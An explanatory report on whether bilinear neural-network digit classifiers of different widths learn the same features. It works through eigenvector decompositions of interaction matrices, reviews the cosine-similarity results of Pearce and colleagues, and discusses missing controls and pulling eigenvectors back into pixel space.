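# Whether neural networks of different sizes learn the same features, and how to compare their eigenvectors

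## Features, width and the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer

Comparing the features of neural networks of different sizes is a problem in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's outputs by its internal computations. Two networks trained separately can solve the same task about equally well, and researchers want to know whether they rely on the same patterns in the data. A difference in size makes this harder to check, because the networks store their patterns as vectors of different lengths and because it is unclear what "the same pattern" would mean. The running example is a small handwritten-digit classifier whose design lets researchers compute its features exactly from its weights.

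### Networks, runs and features

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The digit classifier takes an image of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as a vector $x$ with 784 entries, and outputs ten scores, one for each digit. Its answer is the digit with the highest score. The hidden layers between input and output each produce a vector, and a layer's width $d$ is the number of entries in its vector. In this report, "size" means width unless stated otherwise. A classifier of width 300 multiplies $x$ by a 300-by-784 matrix $E$, called the embedding, to get a hidden vector $h = Ex$ with 300 entries. A classifier of width 30 uses a 30-by-784 matrix.

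The entries of such matrices are the network's weights, which are learned in training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) characterises a deep learning system by its architecture, a dataset, a task expressed as an objective that measures performance, and a learning rule that adjusts the weights step by step from a random starting point. A run is one training of a network from its own random draw of initial weights. Two runs that differ only in that draw may still end with quite different weights.

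A single entry of the hidden vector (a "neuron") often doesn't stand for one recognisable thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes neurons that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, and gives this as the reason researchers moved from single neurons to other units. The usual replacement is a direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, the inner product $v \cdot h = v_1h_1 + \dots + v_dh_d$ measures how far $h$ points along $v$, and a network may respond to that quantity even though no single neuron carries it. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) defines features in this way, as computational roles that attach to particular directions. The survey also counts curved surfaces as features, and requires that a feature causally affect the behaviour it stands for. Here a feature is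 a direction in a network's input or hidden space to which the network responds, whether or not a person could name it.

Whether separate runs find the same features matters mostly for practical reasons. Analyzing a network is slow, and if every run learns its own features, the findings apply only to one set of weights. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the optimistic view, usually called the universality hypothesis, that different networks learn similar features and circuits (a circuit is the part of a network that carries out a given computation). It treats whether findings transfer between model families as an open question. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) presents the pessimistic case. If small networks can learn circuits with nothing in common for one simple task, then a large language model may contain many disjoint circuits for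 a single task, and finding them all could be combinatorially hard. Comparing circuits also requires first deciding what it means for two of them to be the same, a problem that *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) takes up.

The question in its modern form dates from about 2015, when Li, Yosinski and colleagues, in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image networks with the same architecture from different random starts and matched neurons across them. The networks' accuracies ranged from 58.65 to 58.84 percent. Some features appeared reliably in several networks, while others did not. Groups of neurons in different networks often spanned the same low-dimensional subspace, though the individual vectors within it differed.

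### Eigenvectors and cosine similarity

Multiplying a vector by a square matrix usually changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector of a matrix $Q$ is a nonzero vector whose line survives the multiplication: $Qv = \lambda v$ for some number $\lambda$, its eigenvalue. Take

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 5 \\ 5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $(1,1)$ by $Q$ gives $(9,9)$, so $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying $(1,-1)$ by $Q$ gives $(-1,1)$, so $(1,-1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $-1$. Multiplying $(1,0)$ by $Q$ gives $(4,5)$, which is not a multiple of $(1,0)$, so $(1,0)$ is not an eigenvector.

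This $Q$ is symmetric: it equals its own transpose, the matrix that results from exchanging rows and columns. The spectral theorem says that every real symmetric $d$-by-$d$ matrix has $d$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors with real eigenvalues. By convention one scales them to length 1, which here gives $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The eigenvectors and eigenvalues together contain everything in the matrix, since

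$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i\, v_i v_i^T,$$

where $v_iv_i^T$ is the matrix whose entry in row $j$ and column $m$ is the product of the $j$-th and $m$-th entries of $v_i$.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,3)$, both of length 5, the inner product is $12 + 12 = 24$ and the cosine similarity is $24/25 = 0.96$. For $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$ it is 0, because they are perpendicular, and for $(3,4)$ and $(-3,-4)$ it is $-1$. Cosine similarity does not depend on the vectors' lengths, and it is defined only for vectors with the same number of entries.

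### The bilinear layer as a quadratic function

An ordinary hidden layer multiplies its input by a matrix and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, for instance one that replaces negative numbers by zero. A bilinear layer has no such function. It contains two matrices, $W$ and $V$, applies both to the same vector, and multiplies the two results entry by entry:

$$g(h) = (Wh) \odot (Vh).$$

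Write $w_a$ for row $a$ of $W$, and $s_a$ for row $a$ of $V$ (the letter $v$ will stand for eigenvectors). Entry $a$ of the result is then a product of two inner products, and one can regroup it around a matrix:

$$g(h)_a = (w_a \cdot h)(s_a \cdot h) = h^T (w_a s_a^T)\, h.$$

With $w_a = (2,4)$ and $s_a = (2,1)$, for example, the entry is $(2h_1 + 4h_2)(2h_1 + h_2) = 4h_1^2 + 10h_1h_2 + 4h_2^2$, and the matrix in the middle is

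$$w_a s_a^T = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 8 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each entry of that matrix is the coefficient on one product of two hidden coordinates. The classifier's last layer, its head, computes the score for digit $k$ as a weighted sum of the entries of $g(h)$, with weights $u_{k,a}$. The score is therefore $h^T B_k h$, a quadratic function of the hidden vector, where $B_k = \sum_a u_{k,a} w_a s_a^T$.

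$B_k$ contains more than the score depends on. In the example the off-diagonal entries 2 and 8 both multiply $h_1h_2$, so only their sum matters. In general any square matrix splits into a symmetric part $\tfrac12(B_k + B_k^T)$ and an antisymmetric part $A = \tfrac12(B_k - B_k^T)$, for which $A^T = -A$. The quantity $h^TAh$ is a single number and so equals its own transpose, $h^TA^Th = -h^TAh$. The only number equal to its own negative is zero. One can therefore discard $A$ and keep the interaction matrix

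$$Q_k = \tfrac12(B_k + B_k^T),$$

which in the example is exactly the matrix with eigenvalues 9 and $-1$ above.

Taking the symmetric part makes networks easier to compare. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, point out that two bilinear layers with different weights but the same symmetric part compute the same quadratic function. In the simplest case, exchanging $W$ and $V$ changes nearly every stored number without changing any score. Conversely, layers that compute the same quadratic function must have the same symmetric part, because a quadratic function of $h$ has exactly one symmetric matrix. So $Q_k$ depends only on what the layer computes for digit $k$, not on how a training run divided the computation between $W$ and $V$.

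The spectral theorem now applies. Substituting $Q_k = \sum_i \lambda_i v_iv_i^T$ into the score gives

$$h^TQ_kh = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \lambda_i\, (v_i \cdot h)^2.$$

In the two-dimensional example, the decomposition is $9\left(\tfrac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \left(\tfrac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$, which multiplies out to the original polynomial. *Weight-based Decomposition* (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024) proposed this method to extract features from a bilinear layer. The decomposition is exact and has no cross terms, so how much $v_1$ adds to the score does not depend on how strongly $h$ lines up with $v_2$. Each digit has its own $Q_k$ and its own $d$ eigenvectors, which are perpendicular to each other but need not be perpendicular to those of other digits.

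### Sign, size and importance

If $v$ is an eigenvector, then so is $-v$, with the same eigenvalue. The score depends on $v$ only through the square $(v \cdot h)^2$, so the sign has no effect on what the network computes, and the software's choice of sign is arbitrary. Comparisons between networks should therefore use the absolute value of the cosine similarity, so that $v$ and $-v$ count as identical.

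The squaring also lets one eigenvector detect two patterns. *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024), a fuller treatment of the method, draws eigenvectors as images with positive and negative regions. An input that overlaps strongly with only one region produces a large response, while an input that overlaps with both produces a small one because the two contributions cancel before the sum is squared. In the earlier paper, the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 contains 1s of one slant in its positive region and 1s of another slant in its negative region.

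Eigenvectors are ranked by the absolute value of their eigenvalues, because $v_i$ can change the score by at most $|\lambda_i|$ when the hidden vector has length 1. A pattern with a positive eigenvalue raises the score for digit $k$, and one with a negative eigenvalue lowers it. Both signs matter because the classifier picks the highest of ten scores, so lowering a rival's score helps as much as raising the correct digit's. For the digit 5, Pearce and colleagues found that the first two positive eigenvectors respond to the horizontal top stroke at different positions and the next two to the bottom segment, while a typical negative eigenvector responds to an upward curve in the top right, where a 5 should have its bar. They also describe a badly drawn 5 that activated the positive eigenvectors of 5, 6 and 8 about equally. The network classified it correctly because the negative eigenvectors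 lowered the score for 5 much less than the others.

The top eigenvectors are those with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. Keeping only the top $r$ gives the closest approximation to $Q_k$ of any rank-$r$ matrix (a sum of $r$ terms of the form $\lambda vv^T$). Dropping the eigenvalue $-1$ from the example leaves $\tfrac92(h_1+h_2)^2$. This still gives the exact value, 18, at $h = (1,1)$, but it gives 4.5 instead of 4 at $(1,0)$ and 0 instead of $-2$ at $(1,-1)$. In trained digit classifiers, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg kept 10 of 300 eigenvectors per digit and lost less than one percent of accuracy.

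The case of $(1,-1)$ shows a limit of ranking by eigenvalue. An eigenvalue measures strength in the weights, but whether that strength matters depends on which hidden vectors occur. Sharkey similarly notes that the directions of a layer's output depend on the inputs as well as the weights. When Pearce, Dooms and Rigg instead ranked eigenvectors by their average contribution over real images, those resembling whole digits tended to rank higher, and the top one often had the largest or second-largest eigenvalue. The two rankings roughly agree, which is good enough for identifying a network's main features but leaves some doubt about any claim that depends on the exact order.

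### Reading features from weights alone

The derivation uses no images, so anyone with $W$, $V$ and the head can compute $Q_k$ and its eigenvectors without running the network. Ordinary layers don't permit this, and Sharkey explains why by writing a layer's output as a linear part, $Wx$, times a "modifier" that depends on the input. With ReLU, the function that replaces negatives by zero, the modifier is a list of ones and zeros that marks which neurons are on, and in general the only way to find it is to pass the input through the layer. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes the same obstacle geometrically. Such a layer cuts the input space into many flat-sided regions and applies a different linear map in each. In a bilinear layer the modifier is a linear function of the input, so a fixed array of weights describes the layer exactly,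 as the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) puts it.

This matters when comparing two networks, because features from methods that analyse a network's activity on a dataset depend partly on that dataset. Two lists of features might therefore differ, or agree, because of the examples chosen. Computing eigenvectors from the weights avoids that choice, though the eigenvectors still depend on how the network was trained. Pearce and colleagues found that classifiers trained without added noise had top eigenvectors concentrated on a few outlying pixels, a sign of overfitting, and that adding noise removed this artefact.

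*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) calls a bilinear architecture an unconventional design choice, and Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that methods of this kind exclude most state-of-the-art networks. Performance does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least in small models. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models for the same number of passes over the data, and the bilinear version reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for a widely used alternative (lower is better). With equal training time, the gap nearly disappeared.

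A second, mathematical restriction is that the eigenvectors of one matrix are perpendicular whether or not the patterns in the data are. If a network relies on two overlapping strokes, the decomposition has to split or mix them. Pearce and colleagues therefore don't guarantee that each eigenvector stands for one thing.

### Vectors of unequal length

Suppose one run produces a classifier of width 30 and another produces one of width 300. For the digit 3, the first classifier has a 30-by-30 interaction matrix, whose top eigenvector has 30 entries, and the second has a 300-by-300 matrix, whose top eigenvector has 300. The cosine similarity between these two eigenvectors is undefined, because an inner product multiplies entries in the same position and the shorter vector has no entries after the thirtieth.

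Coordinate 17 of one network has nothing to do with coordinate 17 of the other, so appending 270 zeros to the shorter vector would not make the comparison meaningful. The same problem arises when the widths are equal, because any network's hidden space can be rotated without changing its scores. Suppose we replace $E$ by $RE$, $W$ by $WR^T$ and $V$ by $VR^T$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix, so $R^TR = I$. Then $WR^TREx = WEx$, and likewise for $V$, so every score for every image stays the same. But the interaction matrix becomes $RQ_kR^T$, and each eigenvector $v_i$ becomes $Rv_i$ with its eigenvalue unchanged.

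In the two-dimensional example, a quarter turn rotates the top eigenvector $(1,1)$ to $(-1,1)$. The top eigenvectors of the two networks then have a cosine similarity of 0, although the networks compute the same function. The rotated top eigenvector also matches the original network's other eigenvector up to sign, so a naive comparison would pair the strongest feature of one network with the weakest feature of the other.

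Something like this happens between real runs. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, reports that two runs from different random starts learn the same features up to a rotation, so their directions disagree until one set is rotated to match the other. Raw eigenvalues are also unsafe to compare across networks, because doubling $E$ and halving both $W$ and $V$ leaves every score unchanged but divides every eigenvalue by four. Their ranking within one network is still meaningful.

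Each training run has its own hidden coordinates, so eigenvectors from different runs cannot be compared directly in them, even when the networks have the same width. Unequal widths only make the problem more obvious, because the eigenvectors then have different numbers of entries. But digit classifiers all take the same 784 pixels as input, in the same order. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg used the embedding weights to express each eigenvector in pixel coordinates before they compared widths. In those coordinates, the top features of a 30-wide and a 300-wide classifier were moderately similar.

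## What the digit-classifier experiments measured and found

Pearce and colleagues compared the eigenvectors of separately trained digit classifiers in two papers: *Weight-based Decomposition*, from a 2024 ICML workshop (the "workshop paper"), and *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the 2025 ICLR conference (the "conference paper"). Only the workshop paper prints a figure for a 30-wide network against a 300-wide one, but the conference paper tests more combinations of widths. The two sets of numbers are not one series, because the papers scored agreement differently and used different training settings.

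### The classifiers and their training

Both experiments use MNIST, a public collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They also both use the classifier design described above, without biases. The standard network has width 300 in the workshop paper and 512 in the conference paper. To study size, Pearce and colleagues trained networks of width 30, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. If the embedding and the bilinear layer are equally wide at all six sizes, as they are in the standard networks, the narrowest classifier has about 25,600 weights and the widest about 2.8 million.

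Training included two kinds of regularization, which discourages a network from fitting accidental details of its training images. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero at each step, and added noise corrupts the network's inputs. In the workshop experiment, Pearce and colleagues added Gaussian noise before every layer, with a standard deviation 0.33 times that of the vector it was added to. In the conference experiment, they added noise with a norm of 0.5 to the images, which is more than the norm of an average digit, about 0.3 on the same scale.

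| | Workshop experiment | Conference experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per width | 5 | 5 |
| Noise | before every layer, 0.33 | on the images, norm 0.5 |
| Weight decay | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Batch size | 100 | 2,048 |
| Pairing | best match, positive eigenvalues only | same rank |
| Equal widths | about 0.9 for the top five or so | 0.8 to 0.9 for the top one |
| Width 30 against 300 | 0.5 to 0.6 for the top ones | plotted, no printed value |

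None of this reduced accuracy much. In the workshop paper, noise alone raised accuracy on held-out images from 98.05 to 98.34 percent, and adding weight decay cancelled the gain. The conference paper reports test accuracies of 97.6 percent without noise, 98.1 percent at moderate noise levels and 97.2 percent at a norm of 1. All these networks solve the task about equally well, so comparing their features is interesting.

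### Best matches for the features of a 300-wide network

The workshop experiment uses a 300-wide classifier as its reference. Pearce and colleagues took the reference network's eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues and wrote them in pixel coordinates. For each one, they found the eigenvector of another classifier with the highest cosine similarity to it. They averaged the results over five random initializations of each width.

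When both classifiers were 300 wide, roughly the top five eigenvectors per digit had best matches with a similarity of about 0.9. A classifier can keep only ten eigenvectors per digit, about five of them positive, and lose less than one percent of accuracy. So the agreement covers much of the positive evidence the classifier needs, not only its strongest feature. When the 300-wide classifier was compared with one 30 wide, similarities for the top eigenvectors fell to between 0.5 and 0.6. Widths closer to 300 gave higher similarities.

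A similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and 0.5 to 0.6 corresponds to 53 to 60 degrees. Sixty degrees does not sound like agreement. But Pearce and colleagues point out that in high dimensions such moderate similarities can still occur between features that look alike, and they print eigenvectors for the digit 3 as an example. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose two eigenvectors share a stroke pattern $s$ but carry unrelated speckle, $n$ and $n'$:

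$$p = \sqrt{c}\, s + \sqrt{1-c}\; n, \qquad p' = \sqrt{c}\, s + \sqrt{1-c}\; n'.$$

If $s$, $n$ and $n'$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine similarity of $p$ and $p'$ is $c$. At $c = 0.55$, 55% of each vector's squared length comes from the shared stroke. The rest is fine-grained noise, which a person looking at the picture tends to average out.

The score would also be 0.55 if the narrow network had learned a different stroke that partly overlaps with the wide network's. The printed examples suggest that the networks share strokes, but they show only one digit, and the viewer has to judge the similarity by eye.

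The search also runs in only one direction, starting from the features of the 300-wide network, so a feature that exists only in the 30-wide network would not lower any score. It leaves out the negative eigenvectors too, although these can decide a classification, as they did for the badly drawn 5 in the previous section.

### Comparing eigenvectors of the same rank

For the conference paper, Pearce and colleagues compared each eigenvector from one run with the eigenvector of the same rank from another. This score falls when two runs learn the same features but rank them differently, whereas the workshop's search for a best match would not penalize the different ranking. Between runs of equal width, the top eigenvector had an average similarity of 0.8 to 0.9, depending on the width, and wider networks generally agreed more. Pearce and colleagues conclude that the order and content of the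 top eigenvectors are very consistent across runs.

The evidence supports that conclusion well for the first eigenvector and less clearly for the others. Pearce and colleagues plot ranks up to about 15, with 90 percent confidence intervals, but give numbers only for the first. The vertical axis of their plot extends down to 0.4, which suggests considerably weaker agreement for later eigenvectors.

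Two plots compare networks of different widths. The first compares the eigenvectors of each size with those of a 300-wide network, over the same range of ranks. The second is a six-by-six grid that compares every width with every other, for the top eigenvector only. The grid shows similarity as a colour on a scale from 0 to 1, without printed numbers, and the accompanying summary describes the top features of similarly sized models as "mostly similar". This claim is weaker than the one for separate runs, and it does not establish how similar the top features of a 30-wide network are to those of a 1,000-wide one.

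Together, the two papers tentatively suggest that narrow networks learn something in common that differs systematically from what the wide network learned. The range of 0.8 to 0.9 covers all six widths, so the top eigenvectors of even the 30-wide networks match each other at about 0.8 or better. In the workshop experiment, 30-wide networks reached only 0.5 to 0.6 against the 300-wide reference, even though the pairing method was more forgiving. If the experiments are comparable, random variation between runs can't account for that gap.

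Comparing the workshop and conference figures calls for caution because the training settings differ, and the workshop figure describes several top eigenvectors while the conference figure describes one. The numbers behind the colour grid would be a much better test because they compare equal and unequal widths under the same settings. A large drop away from the grid's diagonal would mean that width itself changes the top feature or limits how well a narrow network can express it.

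### Accuracy after removing most eigenvectors

Both papers also report the accuracy on test images when the ten scores are recomputed from only the top $n$ eigenvectors for each digit. This test shows how much of the classifier's accuracy those eigenvectors preserve, without comparing their directions.

In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy shrinks roughly exponentially as $n$ grows. In the conference paper, they repeated the test for all six widths, with up to 30 eigenvectors per digit, and found that keeping only the first few gives a similar loss at every width. The beginning of these curves is more informative than the end, because at width 30, keeping 30 eigenvectors removes nothing and the loss must be zero whatever the network has learned, whereas at width 1,000, 30 eigenvectors are only three percent of the total.

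The size of the smallest accuracy losses is uncertain. Pearce and colleagues write that a handful of eigenvectors is enough to reduce the loss to 0.01 percent, which would be a single image out of MNIST's 10,000 test images. But the lowest label on their plot is 0.1 percent. They may have meant 0.01 as a fraction, or one percent, which would match the workshop result. The safer reading is that a few eigenvectors per digit recover nearly all of the accuracy.

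Some of this economy comes from how the networks were trained. Pearce and colleagues report that weight decay suppresses the long tail of small eigenvalues while hardly changing the eigenvectors. They measure the effective number of eigenvalues as

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |\lambda_i|\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which equals $m$ when $m$ eigenvalues have the same absolute value and all others are zero. For the two-dimensional example with eigenvalues 9 and $-1$, it is $100/82$, or about 1.2. On the effect of noise, their paper contains two incompatible statements. The main text associates stronger noise with fewer important eigenvalues, and the appendix associates it with more. In any case, a network trained without weight decay might need more eigenvectors for the same accuracy.

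Pearce and colleagues summarize their findings by saying that eigenvectors "are similar across runs and behave similarly across model sizes". The cosine similarities support the claim about runs, and the claim about sizes is supported by the truncation curves, which show only that the top eigenvectors of narrow and wide networks are about equally useful for classification.

Equally useful eigenvectors can point in entirely different directions. Suppose two pixels have the same brightness $t$ in every image. One network uses only the first pixel, so its eigenvector is $(1,0)$, and another uses only the second, so its eigenvector is $(0,1)$. With equal eigenvalues, both contribute $\lambda t^2$ to the score. Truncated to these eigenvectors, the two networks give identical answers on every image, even though the eigenvectors' cosine similarity is 0. Real digits have a milder form of this redundancy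 because neighbouring pixels in a stroke tend to be bright together. Pearce and colleagues refer in the workshop paper to a large number of weight settings with the same performance.

Matching accuracy therefore can't replace the missing numbers for eigenvectors from networks of different widths. It does rule out the possibility that wide networks spread their decisions over hundreds of eigenvectors while narrow ones concentrate them in a few. Pearce and colleagues observe that narrow networks stay somewhat lower in rank, but a few eigenvectors are enough at every width.

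### Missing controls and unreported details

Neither paper reports a chance level, the average similarity that the same procedure would give for unrelated features. This matters most for the workshop result, because the best match among many candidates scores higher than a single random pair would. In hundreds of dimensions, chance is not a plausible explanation for a similarity of 0.9, but 0.5 to 0.6 is harder to judge without a baseline.

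The experiments also did not score the similarity of whole subspaces. Two networks might use the same two-dimensional plane of pixel patterns but with different perpendicular axes, and their individual eigenvectors would then have low similarities. Li and colleagues observed the same effect with groups of neurons in image networks. The reported similarities may therefore understate the agreement between networks, particularly at lower ranks.

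Pearce and colleagues also do not report similarities for untrained networks. Comparing the eigenvectors of two classifiers with random weights would show how much agreement the architecture and the scoring method produce without any learning. Networks trained on the same images with shuffled labels would be a more demanding comparison. Their training data would have the same blank borders and correlated pixels, so any additional agreement between networks trained on the correct labels would have to come from the task of telling digits apart.

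The conference paper has controls for other claims. In one test, Pearce and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize images that resembled either one particular handwritten 1 or the inverted version of that image, so they knew the correct solution in advance. The decomposition consistently gave one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector computed the required comparison. In another test, they used eigenvectors to construct patterns that make a classifier mistake other digits for a chosen one. These patterns caused more errors than versions with their pixels randomly rearranged. Both results are evidence that the top eigenvectors describe real computation within a network, but they don't establish how closely two independently trained networks should agree on ordinary digits.

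The averages can also hide differences between digits. An average similarity of 0.85 over ten digits could mean 0.85 for each, or 0.93 for nine digits and 0.13 for the tenth, in which case the networks would have learned quite different top features for that digit. Five runs yield only ten pairs, and each run belongs to four of them, so one unusual run can shift the average noticeably. Pearce and colleagues also trained classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but they report similarity scores only for digits.

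A later method could supply some of the missing comparisons. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, including Dooms, define a similarity score for the complete quadratic function that a network computes for one output, so eigenvectors don't need to be paired. They test it on forgetting in an image classifier, a network's gradual reorganization as it learns modular addition, an implanted backdoor, and the training of a small language model. None of these tests compares narrow and wide digit classifiers.

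It is also unclear which coordinates Pearce and colleagues used to compute similarities in the conference experiment. In the workshop paper, they state that they computed similarities in pixel space, but in the conference paper they mention converting to pixels only as a way to draw the eigenvectors. They presumably used the conversion for the scores too, since the hidden coordinates of separate runs are not comparable. The exact procedure can be checked in their released code. It affects the result because the embedding stretches some directions more than others, so eigenvectors that are perpendicular in hidden space may not be perpendicular in pixel space.

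## Expressing eigenvectors of different lengths in the same input space

An eigenvector $v_i$ of the interaction matrix $Q_k$ affects the score for digit $k$ only through the inner product $v_i \cdot h$. The hidden vector is a linear function of the pixels, $h = Ex$, so one can move the embedding to the other side of the inner product:

$$v_i \cdot (Ex) = v_i^T E x = (E^T v_i)^T x = (E^T v_i)\cdot x.$$

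The vector $p_i = E^T v_i$ is the pulled-back eigenvector. The matrix $E^T$ has 784 rows at every width, so $p_i$ has 784 entries whether $v_i$ has 30 or 300, and one can display it as a 28-by-28 image. The conversion involves no approximation. The network's response along $v_i$ is exactly the inner product of the image with $p_i$, and the score becomes

$$h^TQ_kh = \sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i\,(p_i\cdot x)^2.$$

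Pearce and colleagues reported the similarities between these vectors in the workshop paper. Cosine similarity is now defined for networks of any two widths. It can still mislead, because two networks that give identical scores on every image can have different pulled-back eigenvectors.

### Two procedures that both give images

The score is also a quadratic function of the pixels themselves. Substituting $h = Ex$ gives $x^T M_k x$, where

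$$M_k = E^TQ_kE$$

is the input-space matrix, a symmetric 784-by-784 matrix at every width. It has eigenvectors of its own. So there are two ways to get features in pixel space. One can take the eigenvectors of $Q_k$ and multiply each by $E^T$, as Pearce and colleagues did, or one can form $M_k$ first and take its eigenvectors. Both procedures produce 784-pixel images and both reproduce the score exactly, which makes them easy to confuse. How they relate is a derivation from the definitions, not a published finding.

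Suppose first that $EE^T = cI$ for some number $c > 0$, so that the rows of $E$ are perpendicular and equally long. Then

$$p_i\cdot p_j = v_i^TEE^Tv_j = c\,(v_i\cdot v_j),$$

which is $c$ when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The score formula above says that $M_k = \sum_i \lambda_i p_ip_i^T$, so

$$M_kp_j = \sum_i \lambda_i\,p_i\,(p_i\cdot p_j) = c\lambda_j\,p_j.$$

Each pulled-back eigenvector is therefore an eigenvector of $M_k$, with its eigenvalue multiplied by $c$. The ranking stays the same, and the procedures agree.

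The vectors $p_j = E^Tv_j$ are generally not eigenvectors of $M_k = E^TQ_kE$ unless $EE^T$ is a multiple of the identity. Suppose $E$ has linearly independent rows and $Q_k$ has no zero eigenvalue. If $p_j$ is an eigenvector of $M_k$ with eigenvalue $\mu$, then $E^TQ_kEE^Tv_j = \mu E^Tv_j$. Because the rows are independent, we can cancel $E^T$ on the left, and multiplying by the inverse of $Q_k$ gives $EE^Tv_j = (\mu/\lambda_j)v_j$. So $v_j$ must be an eigenvector of both $Q_k$ and $EE^T$. The ten digits share one embedding but have ten different sets of eigenvectors, and there's no reason for all of these to be eigenvectors of $EE^T$ unless it is a multiple of the identity.

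When they don't line up, the pulled-back vectors are not perpendicular to each other, even though the $v_i$ are. So although $p_i$ is the pattern that feature $i$ measures, an image of that pattern will usually activate other features too. Pearce and colleagues had a related problem when they built patterns to fool a classifier, because eigenvectors for different digits overlap. They used the pseudoinverse of a set of eigenvectors, which gives for each eigenvector a pattern that activates it and has zero inner product with the others in the set. For the digit 3, the eigenvector looked like a 3, but the pattern built from the pseudoinverse did not.

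Neither digit-classifier paper reports how far its embeddings are from satisfying $EE^T = cI$, but this can be estimated for an untrained network. If the entries of $E$ are independent random numbers with equal variance, the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices puts the eigenvalues of $EE^T$, relative to their average, between about $(1-\sqrt{d/784})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/784})^2$. This range is 0.65 to 1.43 at width 30, a ratio of about 2, and 0.15 to 2.62 at width 300, a ratio of 18. So before training, the two procedures would nearly agree in a narrow network and could differ a lot in a wide one. Training changes $E$ and may move $EE^T$ closer to or further from $cI$, but the estimate is a reason to worry about pull-back specifically when comparing networks of different widths.

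At width 1,000 the condition can't hold, because $EE^T$ is a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of rank at most 784. All hidden vectors lie in a subspace of at most 784 dimensions, so $Q_k$ has a part, absent from $M_k$, that acts only on hidden vectors no image can produce. An eigenvector of $Q_k$ can have a component in those directions, and its eigenvalue then partly reflects weights that don't affect any score.

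The eigenvectors of $M_k$ also take little compute to find for narrow networks. Any embedding with independent rows factors as $E = TU$, where $T$ is a $d$-by-$d$ matrix and the rows of $U$ are perpendicular with length 1. If $U$ is the new embedding and $T$ is absorbed into the next layer, $Q_k$ becomes $T^TQ_kT$. Because $UU^T = I$, pulling back the eigenvectors of this new matrix gives those of $M_k$ exactly. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis et al., 2025) uses this factorization as the first step of an algorithm for compressing networks with several bilinear layers. The factorization also solves the problem of comparing runs, though the paper doesn't present it for that purpose.

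Dooms and colleagues also show how much a feature count can depend on whether layers are decomposed separately or with the whole network taken into account. In a network with three bilinear layers, trained on photographs of house numbers, they measured the effective number of dimensions in the embedding and in each layer. Decomposing each layer's weights separately gave 83, 166, 101 and 229. Their algorithm, which puts all layers into perpendicular coordinates and then takes the whole network into account, gave 2, 3, 13 and 6. These numbers are low partly because the network carries along a constant input as a bias. Without that input, they found about 14 dimensions in the embedding and in every layer, which is still far fewer than the separate decompositions gave.

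### One function with two sets of pulled-back eigenvectors

Rotating the hidden space by $R$ changes the eigenvectors of $Q_k$ but not the scores. Pull-back removes that ambiguity because the rotation turns $E$ into $RE$ and $v_i$ into $Rv_i$, and $E^TR^TRv_i = E^Tv_i$.

Rotations are not the only changes that leave the function unchanged. Let $G$ be any invertible $d$-by-$d$ matrix, and replace $E$ by $GE$, $W$ by $WG^{-1}$ and $V$ by $VG^{-1}$. Every score stays the same, for the same reason as with a rotation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe this freedom for bilinear networks in general and note that it matters only when one analyses layers individually. In the digit classifier, $G$ can be any invertible matrix because there is no nonlinearity between the embedding and the bilinear layer.

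The interaction matrix becomes $G^{-T}Q_kG^{-1}$, where $G^{-T}$ is the transpose of $G^{-1}$. The input-space matrix is then

$$(GE)^T\,G^{-T}Q_kG^{-1}\,(GE) = E^TQ_kE = M_k,$$

the same as before. The pulled-back eigenvectors generally do change. For their directions to survive, the new eigenvectors of the interaction matrix would have to be proportional to $G^{-T}v_i$. Those vectors are perpendicular to each other only if the $v_i$ are also eigenvectors of $G^TG$. For this to hold whatever $Q_k$ is, $G^TG$ must be a multiple of the identity, which means that $G$ is a rotation or reflection times a number.

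A two-pixel example shows the size of the effect. Let the score be $2x_1^2 + 2x_1x_2 + 2x_2^2$, so that

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 1 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The plain network has $E = I$ and therefore $Q = M$. The stretched network has $E = \mathrm{diag}(1,2)$, which doubles the second pixel, and its later weights undo the doubling:

$$Q = E^{-1}ME^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

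| | Plain network | Stretched network |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues of $Q$ | 3 and 1 | 2.15 and 0.35 |
| First pulled-back eigenvector | $(1,\,1)$ | $(1,\,0.61)$ |
| Second pulled-back eigenvector | $(1,\,-1)$ | $(0.30,\,-2)$ |
| Eigenvectors of $M$ | $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ | $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ |

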